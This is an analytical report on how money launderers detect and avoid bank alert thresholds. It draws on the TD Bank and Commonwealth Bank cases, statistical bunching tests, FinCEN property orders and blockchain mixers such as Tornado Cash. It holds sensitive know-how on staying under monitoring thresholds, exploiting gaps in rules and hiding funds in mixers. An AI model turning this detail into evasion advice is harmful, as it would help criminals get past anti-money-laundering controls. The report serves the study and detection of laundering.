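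The largest of the launderers was Da Ying Sze, who admitted in February 2022 to coordinating a $653 million laundering conspiracy and bribing bank employees (IRS, *Queens man admits orchestrating $653 million money laundering conspiracy*, 2022). Sze told investigators that he had tried many financial institutions and that TD had by far the most permissive policies and procedures. Between January 2018 and February 2021, he and his associates moved about $474 million through TD, or 73% of the total.

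Sze made large cash transactions without structuring them. On July 21, 2020, he carried out one for $372,000 at a branch in midtown Manhattan and one for $290,000 at another branch, both through other people's accounts. At the midtown branch, the account holder sat in the background while Sze carried out the transaction.

TD filed currency transaction reports (CTRs) on these deposits, as the law required. But a CTR has to identify the person who brings in the cash as well as the account holder. TD's form came with the account holder's details already filled in, and employees regularly left out Sze. The bank filed 564 CTRs, covering about $413 million, that failed to identify him as the person making the transaction. The $10,000 threshold triggered these reports as intended, but they were much less useful than they should have been because they pointed investigators to the wrong person.

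Branch staff recognised the activity as money laundering. When one employee asked how a day's purchases of more than $1 million in bank cheques could be anything else, a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". Some employees sent internal warnings, but the team that handled them was understaffed and had a backlog. In August 2020 a manager let that team tell branches to stop sending warnings about certain customers unless the customers' behaviour changed or continued beyond 60 days. Several employees took the instruction to mean that TD was willing to accept the activity.

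Between 2018 and 2021, TD took nearly four months on average to close an account, and Sze's network and another group moved a further $168 million through accounts that TD had already decided to close. The delay mostly helped launderers who had already found a bank that suited them, though slow feedback hinders those still searching for a threshold.

Sze is the clearest example of a launderer learning by comparing institutions, but the evidence comes mainly from his own account, and a defendant has reasons to stress how easy the bank made it. The Department of Justice does not identify the other institutions or describe how they reacted. Sze may have tested them deliberately, or he may have kept going to the bank that never turned him away. The share of his money that went through TD supports his account, but he was also giving TD employees gift cards, which would have made employees at any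 bank more permissive.

A network that moved drug money to Colombia had several reasons to prefer TD. It collected money in accounts at various banks, wired it to about 30 TD accounts and withdrew it at Colombian cash machines. TD's policy allowed 15 debit cards per business account, but the network got as many as 46. Some branches accepted photocopied passports of people who never appeared in person, and TD charged less than its peers for foreign withdrawals. About 70% of the money the network moved to Colombia went through TD accounts.

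Some of this activity had moved to TD from other banks. At a meeting in September 2019, TD's compliance managers acknowledged that other banks had introduced safeguards against the method and that the launderers they shut out were coming to TD. Withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts kept growing after the meeting, and overall they rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021. Those totals include ordinary customers, and low fees and corrupt employees probably contributed to the increase. The managers' remarks are still valuable evidence because they come from the bank and do not depend on a launderer's memory.

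### What TD's monitoring missed

TD had about 40 monitoring scenarios. From 2014 until late 2022 it added none and removed at least nine. It made few changes to existing scenarios, and most of those were meant to reduce the number of alerts, and so the cost of reviewing them.

From January 2018 to April 2024, TD's system also failed to monitor 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, a total of $18.3 trillion. The bank left out domestic transfers over the automated clearing house network, which carries payments such as wages and bills between US banks, along with most cheques and transfers between its own accounts. Many of those payments carried little risk, but someone laundering money through them had no monitoring threshold to avoid.

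A bank can monitor a product and still catch almost nothing, as TD did with Zelle, an app for sending money between bank accounts. TD began offering Zelle in April 2017 but did not screen any Zelle payments until March 2020. That August, it added them to two monitoring scenarios designed for wire transfers. These scenarios flagged a personal customer who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But TD capped a personal customer's Zelle activity at $10,000 in any 30 days, so a customer would have had to send more than 90% of the 30-day limit within five days to trigger the rule on outgoing payments. Someone who sent $1,500 every five days could have moved $9,000 in a month without triggering it.

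In July 2021, TD executives told their federal supervisor that the bank was monitoring Zelle with scenarios. The statement was true but omitted how little the scenarios could detect.

TD had also largely given up the routine test that might have exposed launderers who were staying just below its alert thresholds. In this test, analysts sample activity that fell slightly short of an alert and check whether any of it deserved a suspicious activity report (SAR). If enough of it did, the bank lowers the threshold. Early in 2018, after another US bank had got into trouble for abandoning the practice, a senior compliance officer described it to colleagues with approval. TD had effectively stopped doing it by then, and between 2018 and 2022 it tested one of its roughly 40 scenarios.

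The most damaging gap was in the monitoring of cash. In about 2011 TD switched off several monitoring scenarios for large cash activity by businesses, intending to adjust and restore them, but they stayed off until late 2022. In that time a group that claimed to trade in diamonds, gold and jewellery deposited $122 million in cash in a single account without triggering an automated alert. Prosecutors calculated that one of the disabled scenarios would have produced about 161 alerts on that account and another 271 on business accounts that Sze's network controlled.

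Nothing in the agreed facts suggests that the jewellery group knew about the missing cash scenarios, or that anyone had worked out the thresholds for Zelle. When a TD technologist asked in October 2021 what "the bad guys" thought of the bank, a colleague in compliance answered "Easy target", but that was a guess. The group could have deposited some cash, noticed that nothing happened and deposited more. Even someone who only wants to move money learns from a deposit that draws no response, and in a bank's records that deposit looks the same as a deliberate probe.

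### What the bribes bought

Sze gave TD employees more than $57,000 in retail gift cards so they would keep processing his transactions. That was about 12 cents for every $1,000 he moved through the bank. In the earlier example, finding a single threshold by halving the range cost $87,500 on average.

Four former employees who had helped launderers pleaded guilty in 2026. Wilfredo Aquino, an assistant manager at Sze's midtown branch, knew that TD had closed other accounts linked to Sze, according to the IRS's *TD Bank insider pleads guilty to facilitating $2m in money laundering* (2026). A colleague had warned him that the activity "looks like money laundering". A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison in July, according to the Department of Justice's *Two TD Bank Insiders Sentenced for Facilitating Money Laundering, Fraud*.

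The other three worked with groups that sent money to Colombia. Oscar Nunez-Flores opened accounts in New Jersey for shell companies, often with no customer present, and shipped debit cards to an associate in Colombia, according to the Department of Justice's *TD Bank Insider Pleads Guilty to Facilitating Colombian ATM Money Laundering Scheme*. In Florida, Leonardo Ayala unblocked debit cards that TD had restricted for suspicious activity, according to the Department of Justice's *TD Bank Insider Sentenced to Prison for Accepting Bribes*. Gerardo Aquino, also in Florida, overrode restrictions on accounts that the bank had frozen, according to *Former TD Bank worker pleads guilty to $4.8M money laundering* (Once, 2026).

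| Employee | Scale of the help | Money moved | Bribes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilfredo Aquino | about 1,680 bank cheques, with Sze never named on a CTR | $92 million | over $11,000 in gift cards | 46 months in prison |
| Oscar Nunez-Flores | dozens of accounts with over 600 debit cards | over $26 million | about $500 to $2,500 per account | guilty plea in January 2026 |
| Leonardo Ayala | over 150 debit cards | $5.5 million | over $6,000 | two years in prison |
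| Gerardo Aquino | 86 accounts at one Miami address | $4.8 million | over $8,000 | sentencing due in March 2027 |

Ayala received a little over $1 in bribes for every $1,000 moved, and Gerardo Aquino received less than $2. Both took a serious criminal risk for very little money, so a launderer who can find a willing employee has little reason to experiment with deposits.

These launderers mostly paid bank employees to do things for them. None of the announcements describes an employee selling an alert threshold, and branch staff may not have known any. But an employee who unblocks a card can also tell the launderer that the bank restricted it, and perhaps why. According to the Department of Justice, the insiders kept in touch with the launderers while accounts were open, sometimes from their work email addresses, and helped open new accounts when the bank closed old ones. A launderer with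 such a contact gets feedback that the bank meant to keep confidential, and help fixing the problem.

TD could have found this much earlier. In 2019 its analysts studied 74 accounts that were sending money to Colombia and noticed that some shared an address and an opening date. They recommended investigating whether insiders were helping. The bank adopted none of their recommendations over the next 18 months, and it did not identify the five insiders in the case until police arrested the first of them in October 2023.

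### Deposit machines in Australia

In 2012, Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced machines that counted cash and credited it to an account immediately. A machine accepted up to 200 notes at a time, or A$20,000 in A$100 notes. The bank did not limit how many deposits a customer could make in a day. Australian banks have to report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more.

In August 2017 AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency and money-laundering regulator, sued the bank. It alleged that criminal groups had paid in large sums through the machines, often in structured deposits below A$10,000, and had quickly sent the money abroad. The bank did not assess the machines' laundering risk until mid-2015, after it had introduced them. In June 2018 it agreed to pay A$700 million to settle the case. It admitted that for about three years its monitoring had not worked as intended on 778,370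 accounts, and that it had filed suspicious matter reports (the Australian equivalent of SARs) late or not at all.

The bank also admitted that it failed to report 53,506 large cash deposits on time, about 95% of the reportable deposits at the machines between November 2012 and September 2015. It blamed a coding error that kept one type of deposit out of its reporting system.

For most of that time, people who split their cash to avoid a report were avoiding one that would not have arrived on time anyway. They were following the published rule and did not know how the bank's system behaved. They could not have learned this by probing, because a depositor sees the same thing on the screen whether or not the bank files a report.

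The case is good evidence that launderers adapt to a published threshold and use a convenient channel, but weaker evidence for any of the three ways of learning. The groups may have compared the machines with a counter, where a teller might ask questions, but AUSTRAC did not have to prove why they chose the machines. Splitting deposits may also have helped them in ways unrelated to the reporting threshold, such as spreading the money over many accounts so that no single balance stood out.

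### Looking up a bitcoin address

Antinalysis was much closer to a direct query. Elliptic, which traces cryptocurrency for banks, exchanges and police, described the service in August 2021. It ran on the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software, and one of its creators had also helped build an online drug market.

Exchanges pay companies like Elliptic to check where incoming cryptocurrency came from. If much of it comes from a drug market or a theft, the exchange may freeze the deposit and report the customer. Antinalysis sold the same kind of check to customers. For about $3, a user could enter a bitcoin address and see how much of its money appeared to come from sources such as drug markets, ransomware and theft. They could do this before making a deposit, and keep the money off the exchange if the result looked bad.

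Antinalysis removed most of the risk of probing. A bank customer who tests a threshold risks the deposit and the account, while an Antinalysis user risked $3 and got an answer at once, without the exchange seeing the query. The answer also gave a breakdown of sources, which is much more informative than knowing only that a payment went through.

But Antinalysis users were querying a substitute for the detector they wanted to get past. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that the results matched those of AMLBot, a commercial checking service that resold another company's data. When Elliptic tried Antinalysis, it found the service poor at recognising links to major drug markets, so an address that looked clean there could still look suspicious to an exchange with better data. Antinalysis also depended on a supplier that could notice how its data was being used, and AMLBot cut off the account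 after learning of this use.

Elliptic and Krebs investigated the service itself, so their evidence is not a court record and does not depend on a defendant's story. It shows that someone thought launderers would pay to query a risk score. We don't know how many did, or whether the service kept any of them from losing money.

### People who never reach court

Court cases describe launderers who were caught, and careful launderers are less likely to be caught. Sze carried hundreds of thousands of dollars into branches where employees joked about him. A person who spent two years making modest deposits to find a threshold, and then stayed below it, might never have been noticed. Patient searching is rare in court records, but this is weak evidence that it is rare in practice. The records also omit people who tried several banks and gave up, so they cannot be used to estimate how often controls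 work.

The parties also shape what goes into the record. Sze and the bank employees described their conduct while facing prison. TD and Commonwealth Bank agreed to the facts as part of settlements, where each side had something to gain from avoiding a trial. TD had no direct knowledge of some of the facts it accepted, which came from investigators' interviews with other people.

Investigators also tend to collect only what the law requires them to prove, as the cases that collapsed after *Ratzlaf* showed. Prosecutors do not have to show how a launderer found a weak bank, and TD's 35 pages of agreed facts include only two sentences on Sze's comparison of institutions.

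## Statistical tests for threshold avoidance

Unlike court records, a bank's transaction records cover all its customers, including anyone who learned an alert threshold and has stayed below it since. If many customers avoid the same threshold, the bank will have more transactions than expected just below it and fewer just above.

### How to measure avoidance

Economists call this pattern bunching. Much of their early work on it used tax data, where people report incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. The hard part is estimating how many transactions of each size there would have been if nobody had avoided the threshold. They leave out a window around the threshold, fit a smooth curve to the counts on either side, and use the curve to predict the counts inside the window.

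Here is an example with invented numbers. A bank flags deposits of $8,000 or more and receives 10,000 deposits in a year.

| Size of deposit | Observed | Predicted | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $2,000 | 2,910 | used for the fit | |
| $2,000 to $4,000 | 2,410 | used for the fit | |
| $4,000 to $8,000 | 1,990 | 1,910 | +80 |
| $8,000 to $16,000 | 1,370 | 1,410 | −40 |
| $16,000 to $32,000 | 910 | used for the fit | |
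| $32,000 to $64,000 | 410 | used for the fit | |

Outside the window, the counts fall by 500 with each step, so a straight line predicts 1,910 and 1,410 for the two rows inside it. The estimate of avoidance adds the excess below the threshold to the shortfall above it:

ζ = Σ_below (nᵢ − n̂ᵢ) + Σ_above (n̂ᵢ − nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the observed share of deposits in size band i, and n̂ᵢ is the predicted share. In the example, ζ is (80 + 40) ÷ 10,000, or 1.2%. Launderers may have split 40 deposits of about $12,000 into 80 of about $6,000. In that case they split only 0.4% of deposits, but ζ is three times as large because it includes both the 40 deposits that disappeared and the 80 that replaced them.

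The accuracy of the estimate depends on the curve. If the true count without avoidance in the $4,000 to $8,000 row were 1,990, there would be no excess. People also prefer round amounts such as $5,000, which produces peaks unrelated to any threshold. Comparing the same amounts before and after a threshold takes effect helps to rule out round-number preference as the cause of a peak.

### A search for smurfs at a Danish bank

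In *Searching for Smurfs*, Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025) used this method to test whether launderers knew the secret alert thresholds at Spar Nord, a systemically important Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. They studied two types of transaction from 2019, about 50,000 of type A and 250,000 of type B. They did not reveal what the types were, to protect the thresholds.

The method rests on two assumptions that the study did not test. The first is that launderers do not split the very largest transactions, so it is safe to use those transactions to fit the curve. The bank's compliance officers thought it very unlikely that anyone was laundering money through the largest transactions of these types. The second is that launderers who know a threshold will want to stay close to it, because making many tiny transactions takes more time and costs more money.

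Jensen and colleagues sorted the transactions into bands on a logarithmic scale. With their sample sizes, the formula they used gives about 18 bands, each covering roughly a doubling of the amount, so the band just below an $8,000 threshold would start at about $4,000. They then fitted a polynomial, a curve built from powers of the logged amount, with the highest power set at half the number of bands. Such a curve can follow almost any smooth shape, but they had only about 15 bands outside the window from which to estimate its roughly ten coefficients, so its predictions inside the window can be quite inaccurate.

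To allow for chance, they resampled the data 10,000 times and recalculated ζ each time. They treated a result as evidence of smurfing only if at least 95% of the recalculated values were above zero.

They first tried the method on simulated transactions with the same spread as the bank's. They replaced a small share of transactions from above the threshold with smaller ones just below it, on average a little over two for each one replaced. The table gives ζ as a percentage, with the lower limit in brackets.

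| Data and number of bands above the threshold | Simulated, no smurfing | Simulated, 0.1% split | Simulated, 0.5% split | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, one band | −0.06 (−0.32) | 0.19 (−0.06) | 1.20 (0.90) | −0.97 (−1.25) |
| Type A, two bands | −0.46 (−0.85) | −0.15 (−0.57) | 1.05 (0.61) | −3.22 (−3.61) |
| Type B, one band | −0.02 (−0.17) | 0.26 (0.12) | 1.25 (1.08) | 0.12 (−0.01) |
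| Type B, two bands | −0.02 (−0.23) | 0.30 (0.10) | 1.50 (1.29) | −0.27 (−0.45) |
| Type B, three bands | −0.05 (−0.48) | 0.27 (−0.10) | 1.88 (1.47) | −0.46 (−0.83) |

The method detected smurfing every time when launderers split 0.5% of transactions. At 0.1%, it missed the smurfing in the smaller type A data and detected it in two of three versions of the type B test. On the bank's real transactions, it found no evidence of smurfing for either type.

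The test seems to have been less sensitive on the real type A data than the simulations imply. With two bands above the threshold, ζ was −3.22%, meaning the bank had fewer transactions below the threshold and more above it than the curve predicted. Launderers who know a threshold would cause the opposite, so the curve probably fitted badly. In the simulation, splitting 0.5% of transactions raised ζ by about 1.5 percentage points. The same increase in the real data would have left ζ at about −1.7%, and the test would still have detected nothing. With one band, ζ would have risen to about 0.3%, at the edge of what the test can detect. The type B result is more convincing because the estimates are closer to zero, although one version of the test nearly produced a positive finding.

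Jensen and colleagues could test type A a second way because Spar Nord retired that threshold in 2020 or 2021. They compared transactions from the last month before the change with those from the same period a year later, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. They found no significant difference (p = 0.26), and two months of data gave almost the same result. Longer periods showed differences, which they attributed to Denmark's Covid-19 lockdown.

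This is weaker evidence than it seems. If type A volumes were similar to those in 2019, each month had about 4,200 transactions, and the test could only detect a difference between the distributions of about three percentage points or more. Splitting 0.5% of transactions would change them by less than that. Launderers who knew the old threshold would also have kept avoiding it until they learned that the bank had retired it.

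### What the Danish test could miss

The result is reasonable evidence that Spar Nord's customers were not crowding in large numbers under these two thresholds in 2019, but much weaker evidence that nobody knew the thresholds. A launderer who made two deposits a week just below the type A threshold would have added 104 transactions in a year. The simulation added about as many at the 0.1% level, and the test failed to detect them.

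Probing itself would be even harder to detect, because the deposits, whether seven or 100, are spread over many amounts and would not stand out among 50,000 transactions. The test can only find people who already know the threshold and are using that knowledge, and it does not show whether they learned it by probing or by paying an employee.

The test would also miss a launderer who kept every deposit below half the threshold, since those deposits fall outside the window. It covers only rules about the size of a single transaction, so it does not cover a scenario that adds up deposits over 15 days, for example. Spar Nord had other rules and models that could flag transactions below these thresholds, and it did not flag everything above them. Someone probing the bank would therefore have had trouble identifying the thresholds from its reactions. Launderers who gave up and moved to another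 bank would have left no excess of transactions below the threshold.

Jensen also worked at Spar Nord, and outsiders can't check the data because it is confidential. But the code is public, so other banks can run the same test on their own thresholds. Running it every year would warn a bank of widespread leaks, but not of one careful customer.

### Reports of structuring below $10,000

Banks suspect many customers of avoiding the published US threshold for currency transaction reports (CTRs). In fiscal 2025, banks and other firms marked 1.25 million of their 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) as structuring, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025*. That is about 26% of SARs, and one structuring report for every 17 CTRs. The fiscal 2023 total was slightly higher, at about 1.32 million, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024).

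These figures are consistent with people avoiding a threshold far more often when they know it, but they do not measure how often people avoid it. They count suspicions, and one report can cover many deposits and several kinds of activity. Banks also look hardest for structuring just below $10,000, so they will find more of it there. If banks file fewer structuring reports because of the supervisors' October 2025 guidance, which the National Law Review summarised, the total for fiscal 2026 could fall without any change in customers' behaviour.

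FinCEN cannot run a bunching test on CTRs, because banks file them only above the threshold and the excess transactions would be below it. Home sales are easier to study, since many US counties publish the price of every sale.

### Reporting orders for cash home purchases

A criminal who buys a house through a shell company, without a mortgage, can avoid a lender that would ask who owns the company. In January 2016, FinCEN announced orders requiring title insurers, which protect buyers against disputes over ownership, to identify the people who own such companies. The first orders covered purchases above $1 million in Miami-Dade County and $3 million in Manhattan. FinCEN later extended them to 22 counties and lowered the threshold to $300,000.

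Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022), in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, checked whether companies paying cash began to buy property priced just below these thresholds. They counted purchases in $25,000 price bands and compared the pattern under each order with the one before it. They saw no clear bunching at any of the five thresholds.

The same data did show bunching around a tax threshold. New York charges a 1% "mansion tax" on homes sold for $1 million or more, so a buyer who pays $999,999 instead of $1 million avoids $10,000 in tax. Collin and colleagues fitted a line to New York City sales, excluding those in a window around $1 million, and found more sales just below that price than the fitted line implied, and fewer above it.

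Both thresholds were public, so knowing about a threshold is not enough to make most people avoid it. The tax costs every buyer money, while an ownership report matters only to buyers with something to hide, and only if they expect someone to act on it. A small group of such buyers could have avoided the reporting threshold without noticeably changing the graphs. Collin and colleagues judged the graphs by eye and did not calculate an estimate like ζ, so they could not say how large a group they could have missed.

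FinCEN tried a secret threshold as well. In spring 2018 it privately told title insurers to start reporting purchases above $300,000, and it did not announce the change until November. But a rule is hard to keep secret when dozens of companies have to apply it, and by August an article in ProMarket (2018), a University of Chicago blog, had mentioned the expansion.

### Did the orders reduce cash purchases?

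The ProMarket article was by Sean Hundtofte and Ville Rantala, who had compared purchases just before and just after the first orders took effect. They estimated that the weekly value of companies' cash purchases fell by 66%, or $45 billion a year, in a sample of 17 states and Washington, DC. The fall was nationwide, including in places the orders did not cover, and they suspected that buyers feared further regulation.

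The researchers looked for buyers switching to trusts, avoiding title insurance, buying several cheaper homes or moving to neighbouring counties, and found no clear evidence of any of these. But cash purchases by buyers other than companies rose. Rantala told the Miami Herald that the researchers were not claiming the money had left the market. On that reading, many buyers had switched from buying through companies to buying another way.

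Collin and colleagues also used data from the property website Zillow and found almost no effect. They compared 18 counties under the orders with counties not yet under them, before and after each announcement. On average, the number of cash purchases by companies fell by about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from an 18% fall to a 12% rise. Only four of 144 versions of the analysis gave a statistically significant result. Cash purchases by companies fell after the first order, in Miami-Dade and Manhattan, but so did purchases by individuals with mortgages, whom the order did not affect.

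Collin and colleagues traced the earlier result to a flaw in the data. Hundtofte and Rantala had identified companies by a two-letter code for buyer type and dropped purchases where the code was missing. It was missing for 46% of corporate buyers but under 1% of individuals, and much more often from 2016, when the orders began. Companies therefore seemed to leave the market when they were only being dropped from the sample. When Collin and colleagues instead identified companies by words such as "LLC" in their names, the large fall disappeared.

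The evidence suggests that buyers did not leave the code blank to hide. The code was also missing for many sellers, who had nothing to gain from hiding because the orders applied only to buyers. Someone preparing the dataset seems to have added the code later, and a blank would not have exempted a company from the orders. A data flaw also explains why purchases seemed to fall in places without an order. The later study is much more convincing on this point.

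Two explanations remain for the lack of a response. There may have been too few launderers for their departure to be detectable, since the confidence interval includes a fall of 10% or more. Or launderers may have kept buying because they saw little risk. Collin and colleagues favour the second explanation. They calculated that title insurers reported at most 89% of the purchases they should have, and by 2020 officials knew of no property seized because of a report. They also point out that 37% of the reports named someone who had already appeared in a SAR. But banks may tend to file SARs on large cash purchases by companies whether or not the money is criminal, so that figure is weak evidence of how many buyers were launderers.

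British buyers did respond to a similar rule. In 2022 the government announced that offshore companies owning property would have to name their owners in a public register. *The End of Londongrad* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025) found that purchases by companies from tax havens then fell relative to purchases by other foreign companies. The US reports went only to law enforcement, while anyone could read the British register, so owners could expect journalists and foreign governments to notice them. But Britain was also imposing sanctions on wealthy Russians that year, which may have contributed to the fall.

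### Dutch networks after a change in European rules

Launderers can also respond to stricter rules by changing whom they work with. Researchers in the Netherlands looked for such changes after the European Union announced its fourth anti-money-laundering directive in 2015. They took a random sample of suspicious transactions and used government records to trace the people and companies connected to them through family, jobs, ownership or shared bank accounts. They divided these into clusters, which they followed from 2005 to 2019 and classified using police and court records.

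After 2015, clusters with no known crime grew by an average of 2.8 members, counting both people and companies. Laundering clusters grew by 5.6 members more. They also included more nationalities, and launderers had more connections. The researchers concluded that stricter rules had made laundering more complicated, so launderers had to specialise and work with more people.

But other criminal clusters also grew, by 4.1 members more than the clusters with no known crime. The difference between the two criminal groups is well within the margin of error, and there were never more than 17 laundering clusters in a year. Anything else that affected Dutch criminals after 2015, or a change in what the police recorded, could have had the same effect.

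The clearest change specific to laundering was that the laundering clusters gained about 4.6 more companies than clusters with no known crime. This is consistent with launderers using companies to get past stricter identity checks. However, the number of companies in these clusters had dropped steeply during the financial crisis and was returning to its earlier level, so some of the increase may have been an ordinary recovery.

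## Blockchain tracing of mixers and chain-hopping

Most blockchains publish every payment, and anyone can download the full history, whereas researchers need a bank's permission to study its transactions. An analyst can therefore follow stolen money from one address to the next and check whether the route changed after a sanction or a new tracing method. But the ledger doesn't record why a route changed. Besides evading detection, launderers change routes to save on fees, move money faster, or find a service that can handle a large sum.

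### How analysts group and score addresses

The bitcoin ledger records each payment's sending addresses, receiving addresses, amounts and time. An address is a string of letters and numbers that works much like a bank account number, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Addresses carry no names, and one person can create thousands of them for free, so an analyst has to work out which ones belong to the same person.

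The main method for tracing bitcoin is multi-input clustering. One payment can draw on several addresses, and the payer needs the private key to each, so the same person probably controls them all. If addresses A and B contribute to one payment, and B and C to another, the analyst puts all three in one cluster. An exchange's cluster can grow very large this way.

Analysts still need information from outside the ledger to identify who controls a cluster. In *What is The Coin Laundry investigation?*, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists says it took its starting addresses from leaked documents, scam victims, sanctions lists and visits to crypto shops. Once an analyst has identified one address, they can apply the same label to the rest of its cluster.

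Tracing firms then score other addresses by the share of their money that came from labelled clusters. Suppose an address has received 10 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Six came from an exchange, one from a ransomware gang and three from an address nobody has labelled. The receiving address has 10% direct exposure to ransomware. If the unlabelled address got two-thirds of its money from the same gang, indirect exposure adds two more ether and the total rises to 30%. Firms choose how many steps back to look, and each exchange chooses the score at which it freezes a deposit. Some firms also use models trained on blockchain data.

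Antinalysis sold launderers a rough preview of such a score. Launderers can also manipulate the score's inputs by breaking up clusters or routing money through addresses not yet labelled.

### What mixers hide

In a custodial mixer, users send their coins to an operator, who later pays them out in other coins. The public can see the deposits and payouts, but only the operator knows which ones belong to the same user. Police may be able to learn this if they seize the operator's records.

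A large sum can also stand out in a mixer, even without any records. In 2019, thieves took 7,000 bitcoin from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Analysts traced at least 4,836 of them to the mixer ChipMixer, according to FXStreet (2019). Deposits to the mixer had risen so sharply that withdrawals in those days were probably the thieves' too.

A coinjoin is a joint transaction in which several users combine their payments, usually into outputs of equal size. An observer can see which addresses took part but not which output belongs to whom. Coinjoins also undermine multi-input clustering, which would wrongly group the participants as one person. However, a transaction with dozens of equal outputs is easy to recognise, so an exchange can refuse money from a coinjoin without knowing whose it is.

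Tornado Cash, launched in 2019, replaced the operator with smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, along with a scrambled version of a secret. To withdraw the same amount to a new address, the user later submits a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they know the secret behind one of the deposits without revealing which one. Every deposit in a pool is the same size, so amounts can't be used to match a withdrawal to a deposit. The ledger still shows that the money came out of Tornado Cash.

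How well a mixer hides the source of a withdrawal depends on the anonymity set, the group of deposits that the withdrawal could have come from. If a pool holds 200 equal deposits, a random guess at the source is right 1 time in 200. If the analyst has reason to think that the user withdrew within an hour of depositing, and only eight deposits fit, a guess is right 1 time in 8. Users who deposit from one address and withdraw to another already linked to it can narrow the set to one.

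A large sum is harder to hide, because a pool hides someone well only if most of the money in it belongs to other people. If 150 of the 200 deposits belong to the same thief, any withdrawal has a 3 in 4 chance of being the thief's, whatever the cryptography.

### The Tornado Cash sanctions

On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury's sanctions office prohibited Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash, alleging that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it. Nobody could switch off the service's contracts, because the developers had made them unchangeable in 2020. The sanctions therefore work as a natural experiment, since they raised the legal risk of using the software overnight without changing the software itself.

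*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the New York Fed, measured Ethereum activity from January 2020 to December 2023.

| Weekly average | Before sanctions | After sanctions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | 74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | 69% |
| New deposit addresses | 297 | 70 | 76% |
| New withdrawal addresses | 439 | 163 | 63% |

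Such a fall makes it easier to link withdrawals to deposits by their timing. If users spread their deposits evenly over Ethereum's four pools, each pool received about 42 a day before the fall and about 11 after it. Someone who withdrew within a day of depositing then had about a quarter as many deposits to hide among.

Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, found a steeper fall. They followed Tornado Cash on Ethereum and two other blockchains until June 2025, and reported that transactions on all three dropped by more than 90% within a month. However, their pre-sanctions average for Ethereum, more than 3,800 deposits a week, seems too high. At that rate, users would have made all 201,751 of the Ethereum deposits they counted in about a year, but the count covers more than five years. The average may describe a busy period, and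 the New York Fed's average fits the total much better.

The two studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that users rushed to withdraw at first, but the balances of the three smaller Ethereum pools later rose above their earlier average. Only the largest pool, which takes deposits of 100 ether, stayed below it. Cristodaro and colleagues wrote that the Ethereum pools had held more than 200,000 ether, lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months, and kept shrinking. But subtracting withdrawals from deposits in their data leaves about 148,000 ether in June 2025. That is a fall of roughly a quarter, which is closer to what Brownworth and colleagues found.

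In both studies, usage dropped sharply in the week of the announcement and stayed low. It is harder to tell whether launderers left, because the counts include every user, and people who only wanted privacy had more reason to obey than criminals did. For example, if launderers made 250 of 1,000 weekly deposits before the sanctions, total deposits could fall by 74%, to 260, even if no launderers left.

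There was little sign of users moving to a similar service. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy*, a 2022 paper, found that daily deposits initially fell by about 83%, with only a tiny increase at a rival mixer that had been almost unused in July. Cristodaro and colleagues note that their data would not show users who had moved to private swaps or other blockchains.

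North Korea's hackers are a clearer example of displacement. They used a mixer called Sinbad until police seized it in November 2023. In March 2024 the tracing firm Elliptic reported that they had returned to Tornado Cash, probably because few large mixers were left. Tornado Cash was still under US sanctions, but the hackers were already under sanctions themselves and cared more about whether the service worked.

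The sanctions also put pressure on the companies that process Ethereum transactions. Firms called builders choose which waiting transactions go into a block, and validators called proposers choose among the finished blocks. In the first year of the sanctions, the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions rose. A federal court upheld the sanctions on August 17, 2023, and by the end of that month, according to Brownworth and colleagues, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including those transactions.

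The study attributes the change to the court's ruling. But less than a week later, on August 23, prosecutors announced criminal charges against two of Tornado Cash's developers. The charges may have frightened builders at least as much as the ruling did, and the study can't separate the two effects.

Even this much compliance did little to stop anyone willing to wait. One firm, Titan Builder, built 10.6% of blocks and kept accepting Tornado Cash transactions. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so a user who depended on Titan alone would have waited about two minutes on average. Blocks with Tornado Cash transactions earned lower fees than others, so users weren't paying extra to have them included. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the companies still accepting these transactions did so on principle.

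An appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers in sanctioning Tornado Cash, because the mixer's unchangeable smart contracts are not property that the Treasury can block. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Cristodaro and colleagues found no real recovery in the mixer's use over the next three months. Users may have stayed away because a pool with few deposits offers little privacy, or because one of the developers was still facing trial. In August 2025, a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitter but couldn't agree on the laundering and sanctions charges.

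### Following money from one blockchain to another

Launderers who chain-hop use bridges, which move a token between blockchains, or swap services, which exchange one currency for another. The sender's address doesn't appear on the second blockchain, so address clustering alone can't trace the funds there.

Analysts can use amounts and times to trace funds swapped from one blockchain to another. Suppose someone sends 10 ether to a swap service when 1 ether is worth 0.03 bitcoin, and the service keeps 0.5%. The analyst looks for a payment of about 0.2985 bitcoin shortly afterwards. If 5,000 bitcoin payments appear in the next 20 minutes and 1 in 1,000 is close enough to that amount, about five will match by chance. But if the analyst has already identified the addresses that the service pays from, and those made only 50 of the payments, the expected number of chance matches drops to 0.05,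 so a single match is probably the right one.

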